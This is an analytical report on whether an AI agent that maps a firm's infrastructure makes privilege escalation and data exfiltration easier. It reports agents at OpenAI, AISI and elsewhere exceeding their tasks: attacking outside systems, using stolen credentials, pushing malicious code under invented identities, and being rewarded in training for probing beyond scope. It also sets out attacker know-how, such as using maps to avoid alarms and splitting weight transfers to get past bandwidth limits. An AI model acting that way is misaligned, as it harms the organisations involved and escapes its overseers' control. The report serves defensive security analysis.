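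A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

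Overreach looks rare among all the agents OpenAI started, but common among those that used the main board. Only 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents were on the board, and most agents may never have found it or had a reason to look for it. But among 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, so excessive persistence doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. METR notes that agents received assignments from one another on the board and may have treated them as instructions. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate in some settings, which could have made them more willing to accept such requests. The risk is lower for a firm that uses a single mapping agent than for one that runs many agents that can write to a shared space.

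METR's counts are more reliable than its findings about motives. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. METR warns that this model, which had also taken part in the incident, made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR didn't examine the training runs or the attack on OpenAI's cluster, so OpenAI is the only source for those events.

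### Why the agents overstepped

OpenAI looked for the causes in records of past training and test runs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for probing infrastructure outside the bounds of the task.

In one example, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time match a given value. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment and discovered that its browser had full administrator rights. It used them to change the time and received a reward.

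Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model that drove the Hugging Face attack. It was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or broken. This fits the explanation that the model had learned to search its surroundings when it got stuck, but a similar training run without those rewards would test this better.

Impossible tasks gave agents many occasions to get stuck. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent that can't find a solution faces much the same problem either way.

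OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning effort, meaning more room to work through a problem, were more likely to take part in the message board. Hard tasks take longer, so the effects of difficulty and working time are hard to separate fully. However, OpenAI set the effort levels itself, which makes it more plausible that the extra effort contributed. Extra time helps an agent that is making progress, but an agent with no permitted way forward can spend it looking for ways that aren't permitted.

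### How much the production set-up changes

OpenAI replies that its customers don't use agents under these conditions. Codex, its coding agent, runs in a harness with standing instructions that encourage it to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and instructions could reduce such compromises to less than 1% of the rate under the simpler prompts OpenAI uses in research.

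This is encouraging because it suggests that a firm can greatly reduce an agent's inclination to overstep without making the agent less capable. The agents in July knew they were out of scope, so it may be surprising that instructions helped so much here. One possible reason is that ExploitGym's instructions mostly told agents which methods would count towards a pass, so an agent could read them as scoring rules, whereas Codex's instructions concern conduct more generally.

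A relative figure isn't enough to work out how often the guarded agents still overstepped. If unguarded agents compromised other systems in half of their runs, 1% of that rate would be one run in 200. A firm that ran its agent daily would reach 200 runs in under seven months. An agent should have less reason to overstep when mapping than in a hacking test full of impossible tasks, so the real rate could be far lower. But a firm that puts a model in its own harness with a brief prompt can't assume it has the same protection as a Codex user.

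### Overreach without an escape

The agents at OpenAI had to defeat technical barriers to reach Hugging Face. In tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, agents went beyond their task without having to defeat any. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access. It had not told them to avoid using it against outsiders.

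In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. This implies Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are unreliable estimates of how the models tend to behave, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent used invented identities to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused.

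AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. Like AISI's agents, the example firm's agent has broad permissions, and only its instructions set a narrower scope. A strong sandbox wouldn't stop such an agent from misusing access it already has.

AISI's results also suggest that impossible tasks don't fully explain why agents overstep. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they couldn't finish without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that their actions affected the real world. An agent on a simulated network might mistake a real website for part of the exercise. That mistake is less likely when a firm tells an agent to document its live systems.

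Some experts put more of the blame on the people running the tests. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that they attributed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Better environments would certainly have limited the harm, but the weaknesses don't explain why the agents used them, and many company networks have weaknesses too.

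### Cases from ordinary tasks

Hacking tests may make agents more willing to hack things outside the test, so cases that began with other work are more informative about mapping. OpenAI's earliest examples, the spreadsheet and the protein file, both began with other work. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reports more such cases, which researchers at Transluce, an AI research group, and Corridor, a security company, found in September.

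In one newly reported case, an agent had to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it ran into obstacles, it tested for security weaknesses as another way to get the information. Jack Cable, a co-founder of Corridor, told Sabin that the hacks the researchers saw were "quite limited, quite rudimentary", but found it concerning that they happened at all. In many of the newly reported cases, agents were accessing databases and websites that were already public.

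The divorce-records case is probably the closest match to an inventory task, because the agent only had to collect information to do what its user wanted. An agent that can't look up who owns a database faces a similar obstacle.

Consumers' agents have also gone beyond their tasks. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and that the request led to what Axios calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

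In *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the security firm Irregular studied agents inside the network of a fictional company called MegaCorp. It gave them routine jobs such as researching documents and maintaining backup archives. Irregular reports that agents found weaknesses, gained greater privileges, disabled security tools and moved data out while trying to finish these jobs, although nobody had asked them to attack anything.

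MegaCorp resembles the example firm more than a hacking test does. But Irregular built it as a proof of concept, to find out whether agents could decide on their own to attack. The wording of the tasks and the choice of obstacles can strongly affect the result. The study is good evidence that routine work can lead to a break-in, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens.

The same problem affects the reported incidents, which people noticed because something had gone wrong. An agent that failed to find a divorce record and said so would attract no attention. Sabin reports that OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during testing. AI companies and researchers are also investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models went outside the bounds of their tests. These numbers show that agents exceed their limits in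 many more cases than the few famous ones, but the rate can't be calculated without the total number of runs.

### Whether a mapping task makes overreach likelier

An agent mapping infrastructure will often get stuck, which is the strongest reason to expect it to overreach. Among the example firm's 200 systems, some won't respond to the scanner, some will reject the agent's account, and some will have no recorded owner. If the firm insists on a complete inventory but doesn't give the agent enough access to compile one, it has set an impossible task, much as OpenAI did with the spreadsheet. NIST's inventory control, which covers every component, could easily lead a firm to demand a complete inventory.

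However, a mapping agent can do most of its job without reading every system, whereas an ExploitGym agent fails unless it retrieves the hidden text. A map that documents 194 systems and marks six as unreadable is still useful, and the firm can learn something from the gaps about who has access to what. An agent has less reason to force its way into a system if "no access" is an acceptable answer. Whether it treats that answer as acceptable probably depends on its instructions and training. The agent that changed the time on a post, for example, had earned its reward by not giving up.

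Mapping jobs may also be shorter than the runs of OpenAI's agents, many of which lasted days. The simulated network scans by Örsdemir and colleagues took ten minutes. This difference is less reassuring for products that map continuously, such as AWS's agent.

Some actions that counted as overreach in OpenAI's tests, such as scanning the network and listing clusters, would be legitimate in a mapping job. Fewer of the agent's actions would then count as violations, but it would still gain the same knowledge.

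There is little reason to think that mapping makes an agent more inclined to exceed its task than other work with as many obstacles. The danger comes more from demanding a complete result without granting the access needed to produce it. These incidents cannot settle the question, because none included a comparable group of agents with a mapping task.

### Whether it makes overreach harder to notice

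The case for this is stronger. The port sweep on 27 June triggered an alert because sweeps were unusual in OpenAI's research environment, but staff traced it to a hacking test and let the run continue. If the example firm's monitoring tool reported a sweep from the build server, its staff would have an even better explanation, because they had asked for the sweep. They might well have told the tool in advance to ignore such scans.

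A mapping job also produces so much traffic that a few improper actions could go unnoticed. If the agent checks 1,000 ports on each of the 200 systems, it makes 200,000 connection attempts. Ten attempts to log in to systems outside its scope would then make up about one in 20,000 log records, and a person reading a sample of the log would probably miss them.

Using another account's credentials or connecting anonymously to the internet would still look suspicious on the example firm's network, because a mapping agent should rarely need to do either. The alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests on 19 July concerned unusual use of identities. At AISI, the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

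The agent's written reasoning could also help, because it may reveal a purpose that the scan records don't. In the Hugging Face attack, agents often wrote that they were outside their scope. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

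## How a map can lead to greater access

An agent that exceeds its task, or a person who has taken control of one, has to find a way into the systems that should be off limits. A map can shorten that search, and it helps most when there are few ways in and someone would notice failed attempts.

Escalation means gaining permissions or reach beyond what came with the task. It can happen on a single machine, for example when an agent with an ordinary user's account gets access to an administrator's account. It can also happen through lateral movement, the security term for going from one machine to another. An intruder uses something on the first machine, often a credential or a network connection, to get into the next, then looks around again from there.

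*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers stole customer records from the credit agency Equifax in 2017. They entered through two public web servers, found unencrypted credentials on one of them, and used these to reach 48 databases. The attackers had to search for the credentials, whereas a thorough internal inventory might have recorded which machines stored passwords for which databases.

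### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a diagram of routes like this one. In its simplest form, the points are machines and identities, and a line from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can reach the second. An intruder could take any path that follows the lines.

Suppose an engineer at the example firm sometimes logs in to the build server to repair failed installations, and each login leaves a usable credential there for a while. The engineer's account can administer a backup server, which holds the passwords of the 60 databases it copies every night. The graph has a line from the build server to the engineer's account, one from that account to the backup server, and 60 from the backup server to the databases. Each permission has a sensible reason, and the person who granted one may never have seen the others.

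The graph also shows where to break the route. If the engineer uses a separate, weaker account on the build server, the line from the build server to the main account disappears, and an intruder there can no longer reach the engineer's main account, the backup server or the 60 databases. But if the engineer also uses the main account on a test server that the intruder can reach, a second route remains, and the firm would do better to cut the line between the account and the backup server. In a network with thousands of points, nobody can find the best line to cut by looking at the diagram.

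Sheyner, Haines and colleagues automated this work in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002). They used model checking, a method that explores every state a system can get into and reports those that break a rule. If the rule is that an attacker never gains control of a certain machine, every violation reveals a route to it. In their graphs, points represented states of the whole network and lines represented an attacker's actions. They tested the method on a small network with a firewall and an intrusion detector, and showed how to identify which attacks a defender must prevent to block every route.

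Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, applied the idea to an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They studied what they called identity snowball attacks, in which someone who controls one machine uses the accounts of the people logged in there to take over other machines, where more people are logged in, and so on. Heat-ray looks for lines whose removal would cut off many points, proposes those changes to an administrator, and learns from the administrator's answers which kinds of change are acceptable. This reduced by 96% the number of machines from which someone could launch a large snowball attack.

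An administrator uses such a graph to choose which lines to remove, but an intruder could use it to choose a route. The example firm's agent is already collecting most of the information needed for an attack graph, though the firm hasn't asked for one. The inventory supplies the points, and the firewall rules and permissions supply many of the lines. Software versions can supply others, because anyone can compare them with public lists of known flaws. Singer and colleagues note that existing attack-graph tools often assume complete knowledge of the network in advance. Intruders rarely have that knowledge, but a commissioned map would bring them much closer to it.

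### The cost of searching without a map

A small calculation shows what the knowledge is worth. The numbers are invented.

Four of the firm's 200 systems wrongly accept the build server's identity, perhaps because somebody granted access for a migration and never withdrew it. An agent on the build server is trying to get into one of the four but doesn't know which they are, so it tries the other 199 systems in random order. The four that accept it divide the 195 that refuse it into five groups (before, between and after the four), which average 39 systems each. The agent therefore gets in on the 40th attempt, on average. With a map that shows who can log in where, it can get in on the first attempt.

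Forty attempts take an agent very little time, so the saving is mostly in the risk of detection. If each attempt has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the chance that 40 attempts raise none is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 45%. A single attempt goes unnoticed 98% of the time. (Some blind searches get lucky early, so the average over all possible orders is nearer 53%.)

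The benefit of the map depends on how many openings there are:

| Systems that wrongly accept the identity | Average attempts without a map | Chance that this many attempts raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13% |
| 4 | 40 | 45% |
| 19 | 10 | 82% |

With an accurate map, every row of the table would show one attempt and 98%. A map therefore saves an intruder the most effort on a well-kept network, where mistakes are scarce, because on a carelessly kept one the intruder would soon find a way in without it.

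A map makes a bigger difference on longer routes. If the agent has to make three moves, each with the same odds, a blind search takes about 120 attempts and goes unnoticed 9% of the time. With a map, the agent needs three attempts and goes unnoticed 94% of the time.

A capable agent would try machines with promising names first instead of searching at random, so it would need fewer than 40 attempts. But a long search is also riskier than the calculation accounts for, because many monitoring tools raise an alarm after a certain number of failed logins. Errors in the map reduce its value only a little. If half of its entries were wrong, the agent would need two attempts on average instead of one.

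The alarm rate is the most important assumption. If each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, 40 attempts would go unnoticed 96% of the time and the map would hardly matter for stealth. Some organisations may have alarm rates close to this. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that human testers from CISA gained broad control of networks at two organisations, and that only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion.

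### When the search is part of the job

The calculation assumes the agent already has the map. An intruder would have to make one, which is usually the part of an attack that is easiest to detect. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation's alert *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (December 2026) lists rapid bursts of network traffic from automated reconnaissance among the possible signs of intrusions that use ARTEX, a hacking framework driven by AI models.

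The example firm would expect similar bursts of activity from its agent. The agent may not need to try any logins to find the four openings, because its task allows it to read the permission records. If it then uses one of the openings, the only unauthorised act is a single login with a valid identity to a system that accepts it. That gives a security team much less to notice than the port sweep that OpenAI's staff saw and let pass.

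A login to a payroll server is a useful clue, because a documentation job gives the agent no reason to log in there, even if the server would let it. The firm can detect this if someone has listed in advance where the deployment account normally connects and a tool checks logins against that list. The tool would also have to alert the firm quickly. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), some intrusions with that framework went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

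### Incalmo and the value of a structured record

Nobody has published a direct comparison of agents with and without a finished map. The closest is Singer and colleagues' work on Incalmo, a system that lets a language model attack networks of many machines for testing.

Earlier systems had the model write low-level commands and read all the output. The researchers found that 47% to 90% of the commands in the best earlier system were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network. In one run, 108 commands produced about 54,000 tokens of text for the model to read, much of it useless detail such as lists of files.

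In Incalmo, the model plans in terms of five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out. A separate service in effect maps the network for the model by keeping a structured record of the machines and what runs on them, which it updates after each task. Another service builds an attack graph from that record and suggests possible routes.

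The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They gave each system five attempts per network, with a limit of 75 minutes, and counted a network as a success if any attempt captured at least one important machine or set of data. With the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded in 37 networks and the best earlier system succeeded in three. Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks. Its successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

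The structured record can't account for all of this, because Incalmo changed several things at once. To measure the effect of each part, Singer and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested the reduced versions on ten of the networks with ten models. When the models had the record and the attack graph but not the broad tasks, they succeeded in none of the ten networks. When they had the tasks but couldn't use the record or the graph, they succeeded in one to five fewer networks than with the full system, depending on the model.

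These results suggest that a map is of little use to an agent that lacks the skill to act on it. They probably also understate the map's value, because even when the model couldn't consult the record, the programs that carried out its tasks still did. The experiment therefore didn't test a system with no record. The comparison with earlier systems also has a weakness. The researchers wrote the instructions for the strongest rival themselves, with help from an expert at an AI company, and a rival team might have got better results from it.

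Incalmo failed on three networks, all of which required scans from both outside and inside. The planning model didn't seem to account for scan results varying with where the scan is run. A commissioned map that combined scans from several machines would have made up for this. In many other runs, the model could have requested further routes from the attack-graph service but didn't, so having a map doesn't guarantee that an agent will make full use of it.

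The networks in the study had no defenders, so the results can't show whether moving more quietly would help an agent avoid detection. The models were also old, with the newest from 2025. They couldn't carry out an attack without specialised help, but models have since gained that skill.

### Cyber ranges: attacks without a map

Some recent models can break into an unfamiliar network without anyone giving them a map of it. The main evidence comes from AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack without human help.

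One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network in which AISI deliberately left a route for an attacker to find. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes the attack as 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack.

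A much harder range followed, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a network with stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones a few months earlier, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

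AISI gave the agents only a goal, administrative control of the fictional company's research systems, so they had to work out the network for themselves. This supports the objection that a very capable agent would learn what it needs without a commissioned map. But the median run still lasted most of a day, and a company's security staff could have noticed the agent at any point. The medians don't separate the time agents spent learning about the network from the time they spent attacking it, so they don't show how much of the 15 hours a map would have saved.

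*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made parts of the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked the most recent patches. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A larger network would give an attacker more possible ways in but take more effort to explore, so a map would save more work.

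In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the agents had no credentials and were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network, but an error in a router's settings let them reach internal services from the beginning. The paper explains that this in effect gave them the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The example firm's agent starts with more than that, since it has a valid identity as well as a connection.

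AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version of the range. The comparison should show how much an agent gains from its starting position, but not how much it gains from having a map.

The need for stealth is a better reason to think a map would still help the strongest models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evasion, its success rate was 52%, compared with 51% for the earlier model. If models have become very good at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection, a map that lets them make fewer attempts and explore less would help them a lot, at least where someone is monitoring the network.

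### What a false picture costs an attacker

Deception experiments test the value of a map indirectly, by giving attackers a wrong one. Defenders sometimes place decoys on a network, such as machines with no real purpose or passwords that exist only to trigger an alarm. If attackers lose a lot of time to a false picture of the network, an accurate one must be of some use to them.

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for running such experiments on simulated networks and tests 55 combinations of attacker, defence and network. In one, the defender deliberately leaked a false layout of the network, and the attacker took 3.2 times as long. AI attackers were especially prone to follow false leads, and spent 88% to 92% of their commands on decoy machines. However, results varied a lot. One layered defence delayed attackers by 3% to 49%, depending on their method of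 attack.

The leaked layout is the closest of these to a stolen or misused map. However, the 3.2-fold delay measures how much believing a false map slows an attacker, who may do worse than one with no map. An accurate map could therefore help an attacker by a smaller factor. The AI attackers also date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising a decoy.

Human attackers react even to the possibility of deception. For *The Tularosa Study* (2019), Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues recruited more than 130 professional security testers to attack a network. Only some of the networks contained decoys, and the researchers told only some of the testers that deception might be in use. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results and found that decoys hindered the testers, and that decoys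 combined with a warning affected their behaviour most. Doubt about what is real seems to hinder attackers by itself, at least when they are human.

A commissioned inventory could remove doubt about which systems are decoys. The example firm might have ten decoys among its 200 systems, and a careful agent would identify them from their tags, their owner or the lack of any real traffic. If the agent labels them as decoys, anyone who reads the inventory knows what to avoid. Listing them as ordinary servers would make the inventory wrong, and engineers may waste time patching them. The firm could keep its record of decoys somewhere the agent can't read, but the inventory would then be deliberately incomplete.

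### The objection that permissions are the real fault

Many security engineers would blame the permissions rather than the map. In the example, four systems accept an identity that they should refuse. If the firm corrected those four settings, the agent could know everything about the network and still not get in. On this view, the map is harmless, and an organisation that worries about its map is admitting that its permissions are wrong.

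In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of everything except the key. Engineers have since extended this principle to computer systems in general, partly because designs leak and are hard to change afterwards, while a key is easy to replace. A firm whose security depends on keeping its network layout secret could lose that security when an engineer changes jobs.

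Some recent evidence also supports the objection. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Strong defences can evidently still stop a strong model. The Zero Energy results make it less clear how far to rely on this, because the same model got through that network even though AISI had built it carefully and asked experts to review its design.

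The objection is right about what to fix. Removing the four wrong permissions protects the firm against the agent and against intruders, whether or not they have stolen the map, while hiding the map protects the firm only against people who can't find those permissions themselves. A firm that can spend a week on only one of these should usually correct the permissions.

But Kerckhoffs's principle describes how to design a system, and the conclusion that a map is harmless holds only if the system has no mistakes. Large systems almost always have some that nobody knows about, as AISI found in its own infrastructure. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which staff had several models look for errors in a test copy of the platform its researchers use, with the same settings and defences as the live version. The agents began with an ordinary researcher's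 access and tried to reach things that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.

The models found a route that AISI hadn't known about, which combined five steps and led to other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but judged that a routine review would have been unlikely to uncover it. One model found it for less than £150. AISI specialises in testing AI models for hacking ability and still had such a route in its cloud, so the example firm, where nobody has a complete list of the systems, can hardly assume it has none.

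The exercise is also the closest published match to an agent mapping infrastructure from inside, since the agents had valid access to a realistic cloud environment. The main difference is that AISI asked them to find ways past its controls. The exercise therefore shows what an agent with such access could discover, but not whether it would search for ways past the controls when asked to write an inventory.

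AISI also had a model read the platform's source code without any live testing. This produced the most reports of serious problems, but experienced engineers had to sort through them, and many turned out to be harmless, deliberate or already blocked by another control. A map that an agent compiles only from code and settings would probably also list many routes that don't work in practice. To find the ones that do, the agent would need to test them on the live system, and so make some of the attempts that the map was meant to avoid.

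Whether anyone notices those attempts depends on the monitoring. AISI's basic alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system picked up some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. A good map makes repeated attempts unnecessary, so better maps may weaken a signal that the more advanced system relied on.

Many ways in are much simpler than a five-step route. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. *Cyber chief*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warns that years of cheap technology have left organisations in general exposed to AI that can uncover longstanding weaknesses.

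The objection does give a good reason to make the map. The firm can't withdraw four wrong permissions until someone finds them, and Heat-ray couldn't have recommended any changes without a graph.

For a time, though, the agent knows about errors that the firm hasn't yet fixed. An agent can act on a finding within seconds, but the firm's engineers have to read the map, check that nothing depends on the access they want to remove, and get approval for the change. Verizon reports a median of 43 days for fixing known exploited flaws, which suggests how long that can take. Until the engineers fix an error, an agent that already holds the identity needed to use it can gain greater access.

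## How a map can help data leave

Exfiltration means moving data out of the place where it is meant to stay, for example by copying salary records from a firm's cloud account to a stranger's computer. Whoever does this has to know where the data is, be able to read it, and have an outbound route, which is a path for the data to leave, either directly or through another service.

An agent may not need to escalate its privileges before it can send data out. The example firm's agent can already read much of the cloud account, and it runs on a build server that downloads software from the internet. The main thing it lacks before it starts mapping is knowledge of where things are.

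### What a map supplies

A map is most useful for locating data. The firm's inventory would show which of the 200 systems hold customer records and which hold the backups. A firm that follows NIST's control on documenting where it keeps information would in effect have a list of the systems most worth stealing from.

A map can show which accounts have permission to read the data, as with the deployment account and the payroll backups. An agent that already runs under the right account needs only that information to reach it. The map itself doesn't give anyone access unless it contains credentials. If the agent copies a password from an old definition file into its inventory, anyone who reads the inventory may be able to open the database too.

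A map can reveal an outbound route, though it does not create one. Firewall rules, for example, show which machines may connect to the internet and which addresses they may contact. A map can also reveal routes that exist only by mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. A map based on that environment's live settings might have revealed the error to both its owners and the models, whereas one based on its design documents would presumably have shown no way out.

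How much a map helps data leave depends on what access is already available. An agent that can read everything and connect to any website may lack only the data's location. But even a perfect map won't help anyone take data out if nothing can leave the network.

### Data, maps and model weights

The organisation's own data and credentials are the obvious things to steal. Credentials are unusual because a thief can often use them from outside, without moving any more data. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model over the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors could use models outside their assigned work for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the models included Mythos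 Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The key gave them access without their needing to copy the model, and nobody took a copy. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

An agent could also send out the map itself. An agent that wrote the map knows where the file is and can read it, so it needs only an outbound route. This makes the map easier to take than almost anything it describes.

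Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who copies them and has the hardware to run them can use the model without its developer's monitoring or safeguards. The example firm probably has no weights worth stealing, because its agent's model runs on the model provider's computers. Weight theft is a concern when an agent maps an AI developer's infrastructure, because the inventory would include the machines that store and run the weights.

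### Size and outbound limits

These things differ enormously in size, and so in how long they take to send (size divided by transfer rate). The sizes below are illustrative. Five megabytes would allow about 4,000 words on each of the firm's 200 systems, which is generous for an inventory.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabytes a second | Time at 0.1 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential | 1 kilobyte | Under a millisecond | A hundredth of a second |
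| The map | 5 megabytes | Half a second | 50 seconds |
| A customer database | 20 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| A weight file | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 116 days |

A limit on outbound traffic gives defenders time to notice a theft. When OpenAI's agents attacked its own cluster in July, staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, an agent sending 10 megabytes a second could have moved 200 gigabytes. That is only a fifth of the weight file, so staff would have interrupted the theft of the weights. But the map is only about 5 megabytes, so the agent could have sent it in half a second.

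Tightening the limit doesn't solve the problem for maps. The firm would have to cut all outbound traffic to 50 bytes a second, or about eight words a second, to make the map take as long to send as the weight file does at 10 megabytes a second. The build server couldn't function at that speed. Volume limits protect weights, give some protection to large databases, and do very little for maps or credentials.

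Even for weights, a thief could shorten the 28 hours. Rounding the numbers in the file so that each takes up a quarter of the space would cut the transfer to about seven hours, but make the stolen model somewhat worse. If the limit applied to each machine separately, ten machines sending different parts of the original file would finish in under three hours. A map could help by showing which machines have their own limits and which have none.

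### How Anthropic limits outbound traffic

The fullest public account of limits on outbound bandwidth comes from Anthropic. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included more than 100 security controls. Most followed established practice, but Anthropic described the bandwidth limits as more specific to protecting model weights. The limits slow data leaving the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks like an attempt to copy them. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems.

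Anthropic had to map how data was leaving its internal systems before it could set the limits. It says this work also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the controls preliminary and listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. An accurate record of those exceptions would help the staff closing them, but it would help someone trying to steal data about as much.

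The bandwidth limits have remained in place. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls and wrote that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Another of the ten controls requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and a third rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the credentials are valid. That last control makes stolen credentials useless on a thief's own machine, which a volume limit can't do. The same ten controls appear in Anthropic's next risk report, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted the caveats it attached to six of them, so outsiders can't tell how well the bandwidth limits work.

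Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, it also recommends stronger security across the industry, roughly at "SL4", a level defined in a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND. The report set out five levels of security for model weights, based on the attackers each should stop. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations. Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching SL4 on its own, and ASL-3 is a lower standard, aimed mainly at stopping criminals, activists and corporate spies.

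ASL-3 also leaves out what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned partly that few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk. That reasoning is weaker for AI agents, because an agent that maps the machines that process weights could have the same access as these insiders, and a developer can run thousands of copies of it. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. Its safety roadmap, updated in October, sets a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and of using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI" (Anthropic, 2026).

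The more drastic option is to put weights on a network with no outside connection. Anthropic suggested this in 2025, but in May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Besides the weights, isolation would protect small files such as maps and credentials, at least those that stay on the isolated network.

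None of this hides the location of weights from an agent whose job is to describe the infrastructure. Anthropic (2026) reprints a plan from October 2024 to define all new production infrastructure in code, with the security team reviewing changes. The review makes mistakes less likely, but an agent with permission to read the code could learn how the production systems fit together without scanning anything. The plan also included fake model weights as decoys, which a thorough inventory might expose, just as it would expose the example firm's decoy servers.

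### When the agent sends data out by itself

An agent could leak data even if no outsider is involved and it means no harm. Suppose the example firm's agent has finished its inventory but can't turn it into a diagram because the drawing program on the build server is broken. It finds a free website that draws diagrams from text and submits the whole map. The website produces the diagram, but a copy of the firm's network layout is now on a server the firm doesn't control.

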